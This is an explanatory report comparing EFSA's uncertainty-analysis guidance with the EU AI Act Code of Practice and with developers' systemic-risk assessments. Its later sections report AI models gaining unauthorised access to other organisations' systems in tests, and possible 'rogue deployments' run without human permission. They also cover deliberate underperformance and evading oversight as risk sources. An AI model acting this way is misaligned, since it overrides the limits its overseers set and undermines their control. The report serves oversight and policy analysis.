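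The standard calculation for cauliflower did not account for people cooking some of it. In the invented data, boiling reduced the residue to 49% of its original level. Boiling about 8% of the large portion would therefore bring intake down to about the safe dose, because 1.043 × (1 − 0.08 × 0.51) is almost exactly 1. Pedersen judged it 90–99% probable that cooking would bring intake below the safe dose. Accounting for cooking would have made little difference for the potatoes, since frying or microwaving them hardly changed their residues.

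A decision-maker who saw only the verdicts would have ranked the two risks in the wrong order. The uncertainty analysis corrected the order but didn't change the verdicts, because the recommendations still followed the standard procedure. Pedersen included the correction for cooking only as an illustration. In a real case, EFSA and the decision-makers would have to decide beforehand whether such evidence may overturn a standard result.

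The 33–66% is the probability that the standard calculation, with the right conversion factor, would give a result above the safe dose. It is not the probability that somebody who eats the potatoes takes in too much. The calculation is deliberately cautious, so actual intake is probably lower than its result. A journalist could easily misreport the range as even odds that the potatoes are unsafe.

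For tomatoes, Pedersen called the non-standard uncertainty "minor" and concluded that it made no material difference. The final guidance would allow "minor" here, because intake from tomatoes would have to nearly triple to reach the safe dose.

#### Long-term intake

Dutch children, the most exposed group, had an estimated long-term intake of 92.2% of the acceptable level. Potatoes contributed 83.6 percentage points, tomatoes 7.4 and cauliflower 1.2. To reach the acceptable level, intake from potatoes would have to be about 9% higher than estimated, or intake from cauliflower 7.5 times as high. Pedersen set an upper probability bound for each non-standard uncertainty that could be quantified, combined the bounds using probability bounds analysis, and concluded that the probability of exceeding the acceptable intake was 1–10%.

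This result reveals something about the potatoes that a verbal conclusion would have hidden. If the total has at most a 10% probability of exceeding the limit, Pedersen must have thought there was no more than about a 10% probability that the potato figure was over 9% too low. That is quite a confident judgement to make about a figure that depends on a doubtful conversion factor. It may be justified, but a colleague who disagreed would know exactly what to ask. (In this case there was little point in asking, because the data were invented. For the same reason, Pedersen did not carry out a formal expert elicitation.)

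Pedersen found the sensitivity calculations easy to apply and the probability bounds fairly simple, but judging the probabilities was likely to be one of the harder parts in practice. Pedersen concluded that EFSA might need more specific guidelines and procedures for routine pesticide assessments, partly so that different assessors would identify and analyse non-standard uncertainties in the same way. The final guidance has a separate flow chart for standardised assessments, but a general document cannot list what counts as non-standard in every field.

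### Potato worms and unborn animals

Verhagen and colleagues give two other results as examples, both from fields in which no company is asking for approval.

The first concerns the potato rot nematode, a microscopic worm that damages potatoes. The assessors estimated how many infested seed potatoes the EU would import in the following year. Their estimate was 1.3, with a 50% uncertainty interval from 0.4 to 5. The question is well-defined, because inspectors could in principle examine every imported potato. (Nobody can import 0.4 of a potato, so the figures presumably refer to an expected number.)

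Readers may easily mistake the interval for the 95% interval that scientists usually report, but these assessors thought the true number was just as likely to lie outside it as inside. If half of the remaining probability is above 5 and the distribution is roughly lognormal, there is a 5% probability of about 30 infested potatoes or more. A plant health official planning for a bad year needs that figure more than the 1.3, but it is available only to readers who can work it out from the interval.

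In the second example, the assessors gave a probability of 1–33% that a livestock fetus feels pain or other distress while slaughterhouse workers stun or bleed its mother. The range expresses their doubt about whether livestock fetuses can feel pain or distress at that point, not the proportion of fetuses that suffer. If they can, a great many may be affected, so the assessors also estimated how many female animals are pregnant when they are slaughtered in Europe. Decision-makers need both estimates to judge how serious the problem might be.

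The question about pain may not meet the guidance's own standard. Researchers could agree on every measurement of a fetus's brain activity and still disagree about whether the fetus was in pain. The assessors could instead have specified a pattern of brain activity, much as panels define genotoxicity by official criteria, and estimated the probability that fetuses show it. They would then have had to treat the link between that pattern and pain as a separate uncertainty, and probably the larger one.

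A decision-maker can still learn from a range of 1–33% that the assessors thought fetal pain improbable but could not dismiss it, which may be enough to justify inexpensive precautions. But 1% and 33% could support very different policies, and the range gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Cumulative exposure to pesticides

People take in residues of several pesticides at once, but EU authorities normally assess each pesticide separately. In 2020 EFSA published two pilot assessments of combined exposure, one covering acute effects on the nervous system and the other chronic effects on the thyroid. The assessments are among the most contested uses of uncertainty analysis at EFSA.

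PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, criticised EFSA's use of uncertainty analysis in a response to a European Commission consultation on EFSA's performance between 2017 and 2024. It says that EFSA's calculations found a risk, but that EFSA "corrected" this result with an uncertainty analysis and then told decision-makers there was no cumulative chronic risk to the thyroid. As a result, it says, decision-makers took no action.

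The dispute concerns the *margin of exposure*, which is the dose that causes no observed harm, or a similar reference dose, divided by people's intake. The pilot assessments used a benchmark of 100, and a lower margin indicated a possible risk. Suppose the calculated margin is 80, but the experts have good evidence that the model overstates intake by 50%. The corrected margin is 80 × 1.5 = 120, which no longer indicates a possible risk.

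Such corrections are a normal part of the procedure, whether the evidence raises or lowers the estimated risk. Many food safety calculations are deliberately cautious, so an adjustment that lowers the estimate is not suspicious in itself. If assessors could only adjust towards greater risk, the result would no longer describe what they believed.

But PAN Europe also lists reasons the risk might be greater than calculated. The pilot assessments added up the effects of the pesticides but did not allow for *synergy*, in which substances do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. If synergy doubled the toxicity of the mixture in the example above, the margin would fall from 120 to 60. The assessments also relied on studies companies provided and excluded the independent literature. They left out some of the newest and most sensitive tests, including tests for effects on the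 developing nervous system, because these were not available for every pesticide.

An uncertainty analysis that counted only the reasons for a lower risk would be biased. If EFSA's experts could not quantify synergy, the guidance required them to report their probability as conditional on there being no synergy, and they would have broken its rules by stating without qualification that there was no risk. PAN Europe gives neither the probabilities EFSA reached nor EFSA's reasons for the adjustment, so its account shows what to check in the two assessments but does not establish that EFSA overcorrected.

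Löfstedt and Bouder had predicted that campaigners would use EFSA's uncertainty analyses to argue for bans. In this case, the campaigners accused EFSA of using one to reassure people. PAN Europe objects to the direction of this particular adjustment, not to uncertainty analysis in general, since it also wants EFSA to point out uncertainties so that decision-makers can apply the precautionary principle. The two sides could at least resolve this disagreement by comparing their assumptions.

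### How far the guidance has spread

EFSA began applying the final guidance in general scientific areas in autumn 2018. When EFSA announced the plan, Hans Verhagen, then head of its risk assessment department, said that plant health assessors were already using explicit uncertainty analysis and that decision-makers had told EFSA it helped them. He said the trial had given EFSA a clearer idea of how to develop tailored approaches for areas without this experience.

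EFSA's progress with regulated products is less clear. In September 2026, EFSA still said on its uncertainty page that it would phase in the guidance for these products "over coming years". Taken literally, this would mean the second stage was unfinished eight years after the first began.

The page is not very reliable evidence, though. The statement is in an entry for 2018, which EFSA may not have updated. Elsewhere, EFSA calls the guidance a "revised draft" and explains what will happen "once finalised". It also says a workshop in December 2017 helped experts finalise the guidance, but Hardy's timeline shows that the Scientific Committee had already adopted the final version in November. The page's list of milestones ends with the 2021 workshop and does not mention that the guidance for regulated products has been fully introduced.

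The second stage is slow for good reasons. Assessments of regulated products mostly follow standard procedures, and many of those procedures have never been calibrated. Until they are, a panel can check for non-standard uncertainties, as Pedersen did, but cannot say how certain the standard part of its conclusion is. Companies also need to know in advance which evidence a panel will accept, so EFSA can't easily experiment on live applications.

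Verhagen and colleagues announced in 2018 that EFSA would carry out a second impact assessment in 2021 or later. Such a study could have shown whether panels were following the guidance consistently and how long it took them. EFSA's list of milestones includes neither an impact assessment after 2018 nor an audit of compliance.

An outsider could easily start an audit, because EFSA publishes its opinions. They could take a sample and check whether each opinion meets the guidance's minimum requirements for its type of assessment. This would show whether panels do what the guidance requires, but not whether their probabilities are accurate.

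### The complaints about EFSA's performance

In May 2025, 24 organisations from the food, feed and farming industries called for changes at EFSA in FEFANA's *Open Letter of Business and Agri-Food Industry stakeholders* (2025). (FEFANA represents makers of specialty feed ingredients.) The signatories say lengthy and unpredictable assessments discourage companies from launching new products in the EU.

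They blame the delays partly on the EU's Transparency Regulation, which requires companies to notify EFSA of their studies and go through an assessment of which information can stay confidential. They also say that EFSA's advice before an application often repeats what is already public, and that EFSA asks for more and more data, sometimes because it has changed or reinterpreted its guidance during an assessment. They add that the growing number of guidance documents makes applications more complex and leads to further questions.

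The signatories do not mention uncertainty analysis, though the 2018 guidance may be one of the documents they have in mind. The guidance does not bind companies, but it could affect them indirectly if a panel found a non-standard uncertainty and asked for data to resolve it. The letter contains no evidence that such requests have caused delays.

The industry signatories want EFSA to request only data that are essential to the safety assessment, and more uncertainty analysis would make that demand easier to meet. The calculations in Pedersen's pilot study identify such data. Better tomato trials would not have changed any conclusion, but a more accurate conversion factor for potatoes could have decided whether that use was safe. A panel that does this calculation before writing to the applicant can leave out questions whose answers would not change its conclusions.

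The signatories also complain that EFSA increasingly adopts inconclusive opinions, partly because its approach is often too conservative. Uncertainty analysis might not reduce the number of such opinions, but it could show whether a panel had narrowly missed the required certainty or had hardly any evidence. That would help a company decide whether another study was worth the money.

PAN Europe, by contrast, considers EFSA too lenient, and some of its criticism is about how EFSA reports missing evidence. In its conclusions on pesticides, EFSA distinguishes "critical areas of concern" from "data gaps" and "outstanding issues". PAN Europe says this leads decision-makers to treat critical concerns as red lights and the rest as acceptable, even when the missing data are about damage to genes or the environment.

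It gives the weedkiller glyphosate as an example, saying that EFSA lacked information on the short- and long-term toxicity of one ingredient in the product being assessed, but stated that there were no indications of acute toxicity or carcinogenicity. PAN Europe replies that nobody had carried out a long-term cancer study on that product. A lack of indications means very little unless a study could have found some. Under the 2018 guidance, assessors who cannot judge how much such a gap matters must report it as an unquantified uncertainty.

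PAN Europe also reports that EFSA took no action on studies of glyphosate's effects on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, because no internationally agreed guidelines existed for assessing them. Under the 2018 guidance, an uncertainty is non-standard if there is no agreed method for assessing it, so the missing guidelines were not a valid reason to leave it out.

PAN Europe's main argument about data gaps is legal. EU pesticide law requires companies to submit complete dossiers, so PAN Europe argues that most gaps should prevent approval, even if EFSA's experts think the missing study is very unlikely to reveal a problem. If this is right, assessors cannot substitute a probability judgement for a study that the law requires. They can still estimate how much the gap matters, but only lawmakers could allow a company to omit the study.

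## What AI law now asks of developers' systemic-risk assessments

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of an advanced AI model tests the model, estimates its risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Officials at the European Commission's AI Office then review the developer's written assessment.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these are broadly the models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A *systemic risk* arises specifically from such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and services that use the model.

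Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and report serious incidents. The article does not specify how to estimate a risk or express uncertainty about the estimate.

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, set out in much more detail how a company can comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, but the Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other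 adequate means. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges those means, so it also matters to companies that have not signed.

### Sources of risk and sources of uncertainty

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
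- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk for them to consider: 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight; 10 tendencies, such as colluding with other AI systems; and 13 further factors, such as the number of users.

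The list in the Code's appendix resembles EFSA's tables of uncertainty types, but it covers things that could cause harm rather than things that could make an estimate of harm wrong. A developer could consider all 37 items and conclude that its model might help hackers, without asking whether its test of the model's hacking skill missed anything.

Samwald and colleagues deal with that second problem mainly through their rules on testing. Evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity, the two qualities that EFSA's assessors check in a study. A developer can demonstrate internal validity, for example, by using large enough samples or making sure that the test questions were not in the model's training data. The developer must also put enough effort into *elicitation*, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do, to match the people who might misuse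 it, and must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

These rules cover many of the weaknesses that a food safety assessor would look for in an experiment, but not the reasoning that leads from a test score to an estimate of harm. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods for that step, but they don't have to search those methods for weaknesses as EFSA's assessors do.

Signatories must also develop scenarios of how each risk might materialise, in "appropriate" number and detail. These scenarios need not be well-defined questions. For example, "A criminal group uses the model to attack a power grid" specifies no period, region or minimum amount of damage. An assessor working to EFSA's standard might instead ask whether, within two years of release, attackers who use the model will cut off electricity to at least 100,000 people in the EU for a day. Investigators could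 in principle determine whether this had happened. A regulator would also want to know whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model, which would be much harder to determine.

### Estimates in words alone

Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The Code (Samwald et al.) lets them express the result in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative terms. Its three examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. Since the first two contain no numbers, a developer can satisfy this part of the Code with a purely verbal estimate.

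The word "unlikely" could badly mislead a reviewer. On EFSA's scale it means a probability of 10–33%, but a developer that uses it to describe a catastrophe probably means a much smaller one, perhaps 0.1%. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the matrix entry is the same whether the expected number of deaths is 10 (at 0.1%) or 1,000 (at 10%).

A single score is even less informative, because it combines probability and severity. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 200 deaths both give an expected 100 deaths, and a developer might call either "moderate". But the two risks need different precautions, because emergency services could prepare for 200 deaths but might be overwhelmed by 10,000.

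Samwald and colleagues had some reason to allow estimates in words instead of numbers. They say that how best to understand and ensure the safety of these models is an evolving challenge, and a developer that has to produce a number may invent one. When evidence is weak, EFSA's approach is to give a wide range. This would work for AI too, although some ranges would be so wide that the developer should report the probability as unknown.

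The Code may also become stricter without any change to its text. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, and Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what most companies do. If researchers develop credible ways to quantify these risks, developers will find it harder to defend a verbal estimate, though they could reasonably reply that the Code still lists qualitative formats as adequate.

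### Where the Code mentions uncertainty

Uncertainty comes up in five places in the chapter:

- Signatories must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast.
- They must allow for uncertainty when they set a safety margin.
- They must explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.
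- If they claim that a model is as safe as an earlier one, they must leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing information.
- If they cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, they must take into account the additional uncertainty.

None of these provisions requires developers to state their overall uncertainty about a risk. The first is the closest to EFSA's approach, since Samwald and colleagues suggest time ranges or probability distributions for the forecast. It is rather odd that a developer has to state how uncertain it is about when a more dangerous model will arrive, but has no equivalent duty for its estimate of how dangerous the present model is.

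#### The safety margin

The Code deals with uncertainty about the current model mainly through a safety margin. For each of the four specified risks, a developer must define measurable *tiers* of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer then uses these tiers, with the safety margin, to determine whether the risk is acceptable.

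The margin has to allow for three kinds of problem. The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Safeguards may fail, for instance if users find a way around them.

Suppose a developer regards the cyber risk as unacceptable once a model can complete 50 out of 100 test attacks, and sets its limit at 40 to be safe. The model completes 36, so the developer concludes that the risk is acceptable. The margin seems generous if experts think there is a 5% probability that skilled attackers could get the model to complete 50, and too small if they think the probability is 30%, but the developer can report "36, against a limit of 40" in both cases.

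Under the Code, each developer chooses its own safety margin, whereas the default factor of 100 in food safety at least has a fixed size and a known purpose. The developer must describe the margin in its report, so a reviewer can challenge the choice, but it doesn't have to state how likely the margin is to be sufficient.

Samwald and colleagues give the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what the margin should take into account. EFSA's panels rarely have this information. If a developer had concluded that ten models were below a tier, and outsiders later showed that two of them were above it, the developer would need a wider margin for the eleventh. This requires someone to record earlier conclusions and check them.

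The Code requires tiers to refer to capabilities and allows them to include risk estimates as well. A developer must take its estimate of the probability of harm into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but none of its tiers has to include a probability. This is looser than the process described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in which developers compare their risk estimates with the tiers.

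### What the AI Office receives

A signatory sets out its conclusion in a *Model Report* and must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes the risk estimates, the results of all relevant evaluations, a description of how the testers obtained those results, and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full capabilities.

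The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. This resembles EFSA's rule that assessors must state what their probability is conditional on. But a developer could read the requirement as covering only future changes, such as a new technique for removing safeguards. EFSA's assessors would also have to list the assumption that testers brought out the model's full ability, which may already be false on the day of release.

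Reviewers get at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check its accuracy. If the developer had scored 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of the errors. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

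The timing also differs from product authorisation in food safety, where EFSA gives its opinion before anyone may sell the product. A developer can release its model on the day it files the report. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. The interim report gives the justification and any major changes in the risk landscape, but need not include the evaluation results.

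Outsiders see less of these assessments than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove commercially sensitive information from it. Outsiders therefore could not audit the assessments as anyone can audit EFSA's published opinions.

Comparing reports is difficult even for officials who have the full text. GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily tell whether a lower risk rating reflects a safer model or an easier test.

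### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators need adequate access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous and less certain. If a developer reports an outside evaluation without describing these limits, a reviewer may give it too much weight. The Code does require the developer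 to describe the access it gave, or to have the evaluators tell the AI Office themselves.

Outside evaluators also differ from EFSA's experts. The Code requires them to test the model, but the developer still estimates the probability of harm and decides whether it is acceptable. An evaluator who finds that a model can complete 36 attacks does not have to form a view on how likely a serious attack is.

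### Separating the roles inside a company

Under the Code, a signatory judges both how probable a harm is and whether to tolerate it, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues recommend partly separating responsibilities for risk within the company. A signatory fulfils its duty to define responsibilities if, among other things, it assigns risk assessment to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The people who run those activities manage the resulting risks. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, reports to it on whether the process is adequate. Smaller companies can have simpler arrangements.

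An executive who doesn't run product development is freer to report an inconvenient result, but she still works for a company that loses money if it delays the release. Applying the precautionary principle is another decision that the company makes and EFSA leaves to others. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that the principle is important where the data do not permit a complete assessment.

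### The Code and EFSA's guidance compared

The table lists EFSA's main duties alongside their nearest equivalents in the Code. Some of EFSA's duties are unconditional, and others apply only as far as the assessors are able to meet them.

| What EFSA's assessors must do | What signatories of the Code must do | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question so that a study could in principle settle it | Develop risk scenarios, and define measurable tiers for the four specified risks | A tier can be well-defined, but a scenario needs no period, place or amount of harm |
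| Name all the sources of uncertainty they have identified | Explain uncertainties about the model's use, and allow for others in the safety margin | No complete list of uncertainties |
| Quantify the overall uncertainty as far as they can | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words if they prefer | Numbers are optional, and so is a statement of overall uncertainty |
| Describe what they could not quantify and what they assumed | State assumptions about use, and conditions that would undermine the conclusion | No duty to list what the estimate leaves out |
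| Leave the decision to the decision-makers | Decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable | The assessor also decides, subject to review by the AI Office |

The Code is more specific than EFSA's guidance about some things, especially how to test and what evidence to hand over. A developer that follows the Code carefully will have produced much of the material for an uncertainty analysis. It will still lack a description of how all the uncertainties together affect the conclusion, and EFSA requires that description in every assessment.

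State law in the United States does not fill this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require a probability or a statement of uncertainty. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that called a risk negligible without any basis might break the law. New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely.

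### How the AI Office reviews the assessments

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only receive information from developers about these assessments and discuss them in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

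Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model, either because the information the provider has supplied is insufficient to assess its compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. A reviewer who couldn't tell from a Model Report how certain its conclusion was might be able to use the first ground, though nobody has yet tested that reading.

#### The first requests for information

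The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported them by 26 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that fails to respond, or gives incomplete or misleading information, can be fined, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

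Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

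Mondaq reported that the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Its description does not mention developers' certainty about their risk estimates. The requests come before any formal investigation and do not mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies.

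Virkkunen also said that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to describe risks mildly. EFSA's experts lose nothing by reporting a 20% probability of harm, whereas a developer that did so might have to withdraw its product.

#### The scientific panel

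A panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office. EU rules require the panel's members to be independent of all AI providers. The panel can issue a *qualified alert* about a systemic risk, which can lead the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

This makes them the closest counterpart to EFSA's panels, but they advise on assessments that developers have written, and may never see the discussions in which a developer's staff decided to call a risk "unlikely".

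The AI Office has few staff for this work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the justification. If about ten leading developers each have one such model, that means at least twenty full reports a year, in addition to any for new releases.

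#### October to December 2026

During the autumn, the Commission worked mainly on who should carry out and oversee assessments. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on a July workshop with 19 organisations. The AI Office had proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised some concerns, particularly about how to score financial and management independence.

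The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published a week later, is a legal analysis of how developers should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. Like the work on evaluators, it should make assessments more independent, but it does not cover how developers express their conclusions.

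On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop, planned for January 2027, on *embedded evaluation*, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period and have access similar to an employee's to its staff, documents and unreleased models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes their task as assessing systemic risks, which goes beyond running tests. Such evaluators could come much closer to the position of EFSA's experts, because they could examine how the developer reached its conclusion and form their own view of how certain it is.

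One question for the workshop is how evaluators should report on material that the company has removed from the published version. The AI Office suggests that they could indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions, which an evaluator who has seen the material can do.

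## Adapting the scheme to assessments written by AI developers

At EFSA, the experts who write an assessment also analyse its uncertainty, and they have no commercial interest in the result. A regulator that wanted the same analysis for AI models would first have to decide who should do it, because the developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

### Who should analyse the uncertainty

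The candidates are the developer, the AI Office's own experts and independent assessors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written risk reports, and published reviews of them give some evidence of what each candidate can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has written several of these reviews, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

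METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Some of the private answers reassured METR, and one led it to downgrade a significant criticism to a minor one. But Anthropic also disclosed problems with its method for testing whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, so METR thought it more likely that other experiments had undetected flaws. An official who had only the public version would not have known about the private answers or these problems.

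METR added that it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared later.

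A regulator who reviews an assessment on the day of release doesn't have that later evidence, which may be weak anyway. Suppose experts think there is a 2% probability that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within weeks. If no incident occurs in that time, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if a dangerous model would have only a 10% chance of causing an incident that early, it falls only to 1.8%. Assessors should therefore report their beliefs at release separately from their later conclusions.

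METR's access has varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. METR also had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different sections of the same report, so access may not explain why the second was more critical.

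Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

#### Reviewing an assessment or writing one

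A reviewer starts from the developer's argument, while EFSA's experts write their own. METR's role was closer to EFSA's in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its release.

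The companies did not have to approve the final report, but any of them could have left the project without METR disclosing it. They could also remove private information, and METR objected only when the information was important enough. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

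METR depends on the companies mainly for access. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is more awkward, because Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate. Yet it will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

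If the AI Office appointed the assessors, they would not have to worry about whether the developer would invite them back. They would still rely on the developer to find the evidence, and a developer can miss evidence even when looking for it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them only while gathering material for METR.

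It is probably best to divide the work. The developer's staff would list the sources of uncertainty and give their own probabilities, because nobody else knows the tests as well. Independent assessors with internal access would then judge the overall uncertainty, preferably before seeing the developer's figure, to avoid anchoring on it. Benford and colleagues expect a similar division at EFSA, with a working group preparing the uncertainty analysis and a panel reviewing and adopting it.

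EFSA's 2018 guidance also recommends basic training in probability judgements for all assessors. AI evaluators would need this training too, because independent evaluators do not necessarily express their judgements as probabilities. METR, for example, rated its agreement with Anthropic's claims in words such as "mostly agree" and "uncertain".

### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

A developer that both estimates a risk and decides whether to accept it knows how low the estimate must be to allow the release. Its staff can reach that estimate without lying, by making every debatable choice in favor of a lower number. If five such choices each lower the estimate by a third, a probability of 5% falls to about 0.7%, though each choice may look reasonable by itself.

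As a precaution, EFSA agrees on the threshold before anyone knows the result. METR's March review found no such threshold for one of Anthropic's central claims. Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended), or what kind, would suggest that a model had dangerous goals, so almost any test result could count as reassuring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but in food safety the experts who estimate consumers' intake cannot also change the legal limit. The report also raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Publishing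 a worse rating is commendable, but readers can't tell from these labels whether the probability doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Full separation would require an official to approve each model before its release, which the AI Act does not provide for. Under a weaker version that would fit the present law better, the developer would tell the AI Office in advance what probability of a specified harm it would accept. The developer's assessors would then file their estimate before its executives decided whether to release the model. The company would still make the decision, but would find it harder to adjust the estimate or the threshold afterwards.

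### What calibration would take

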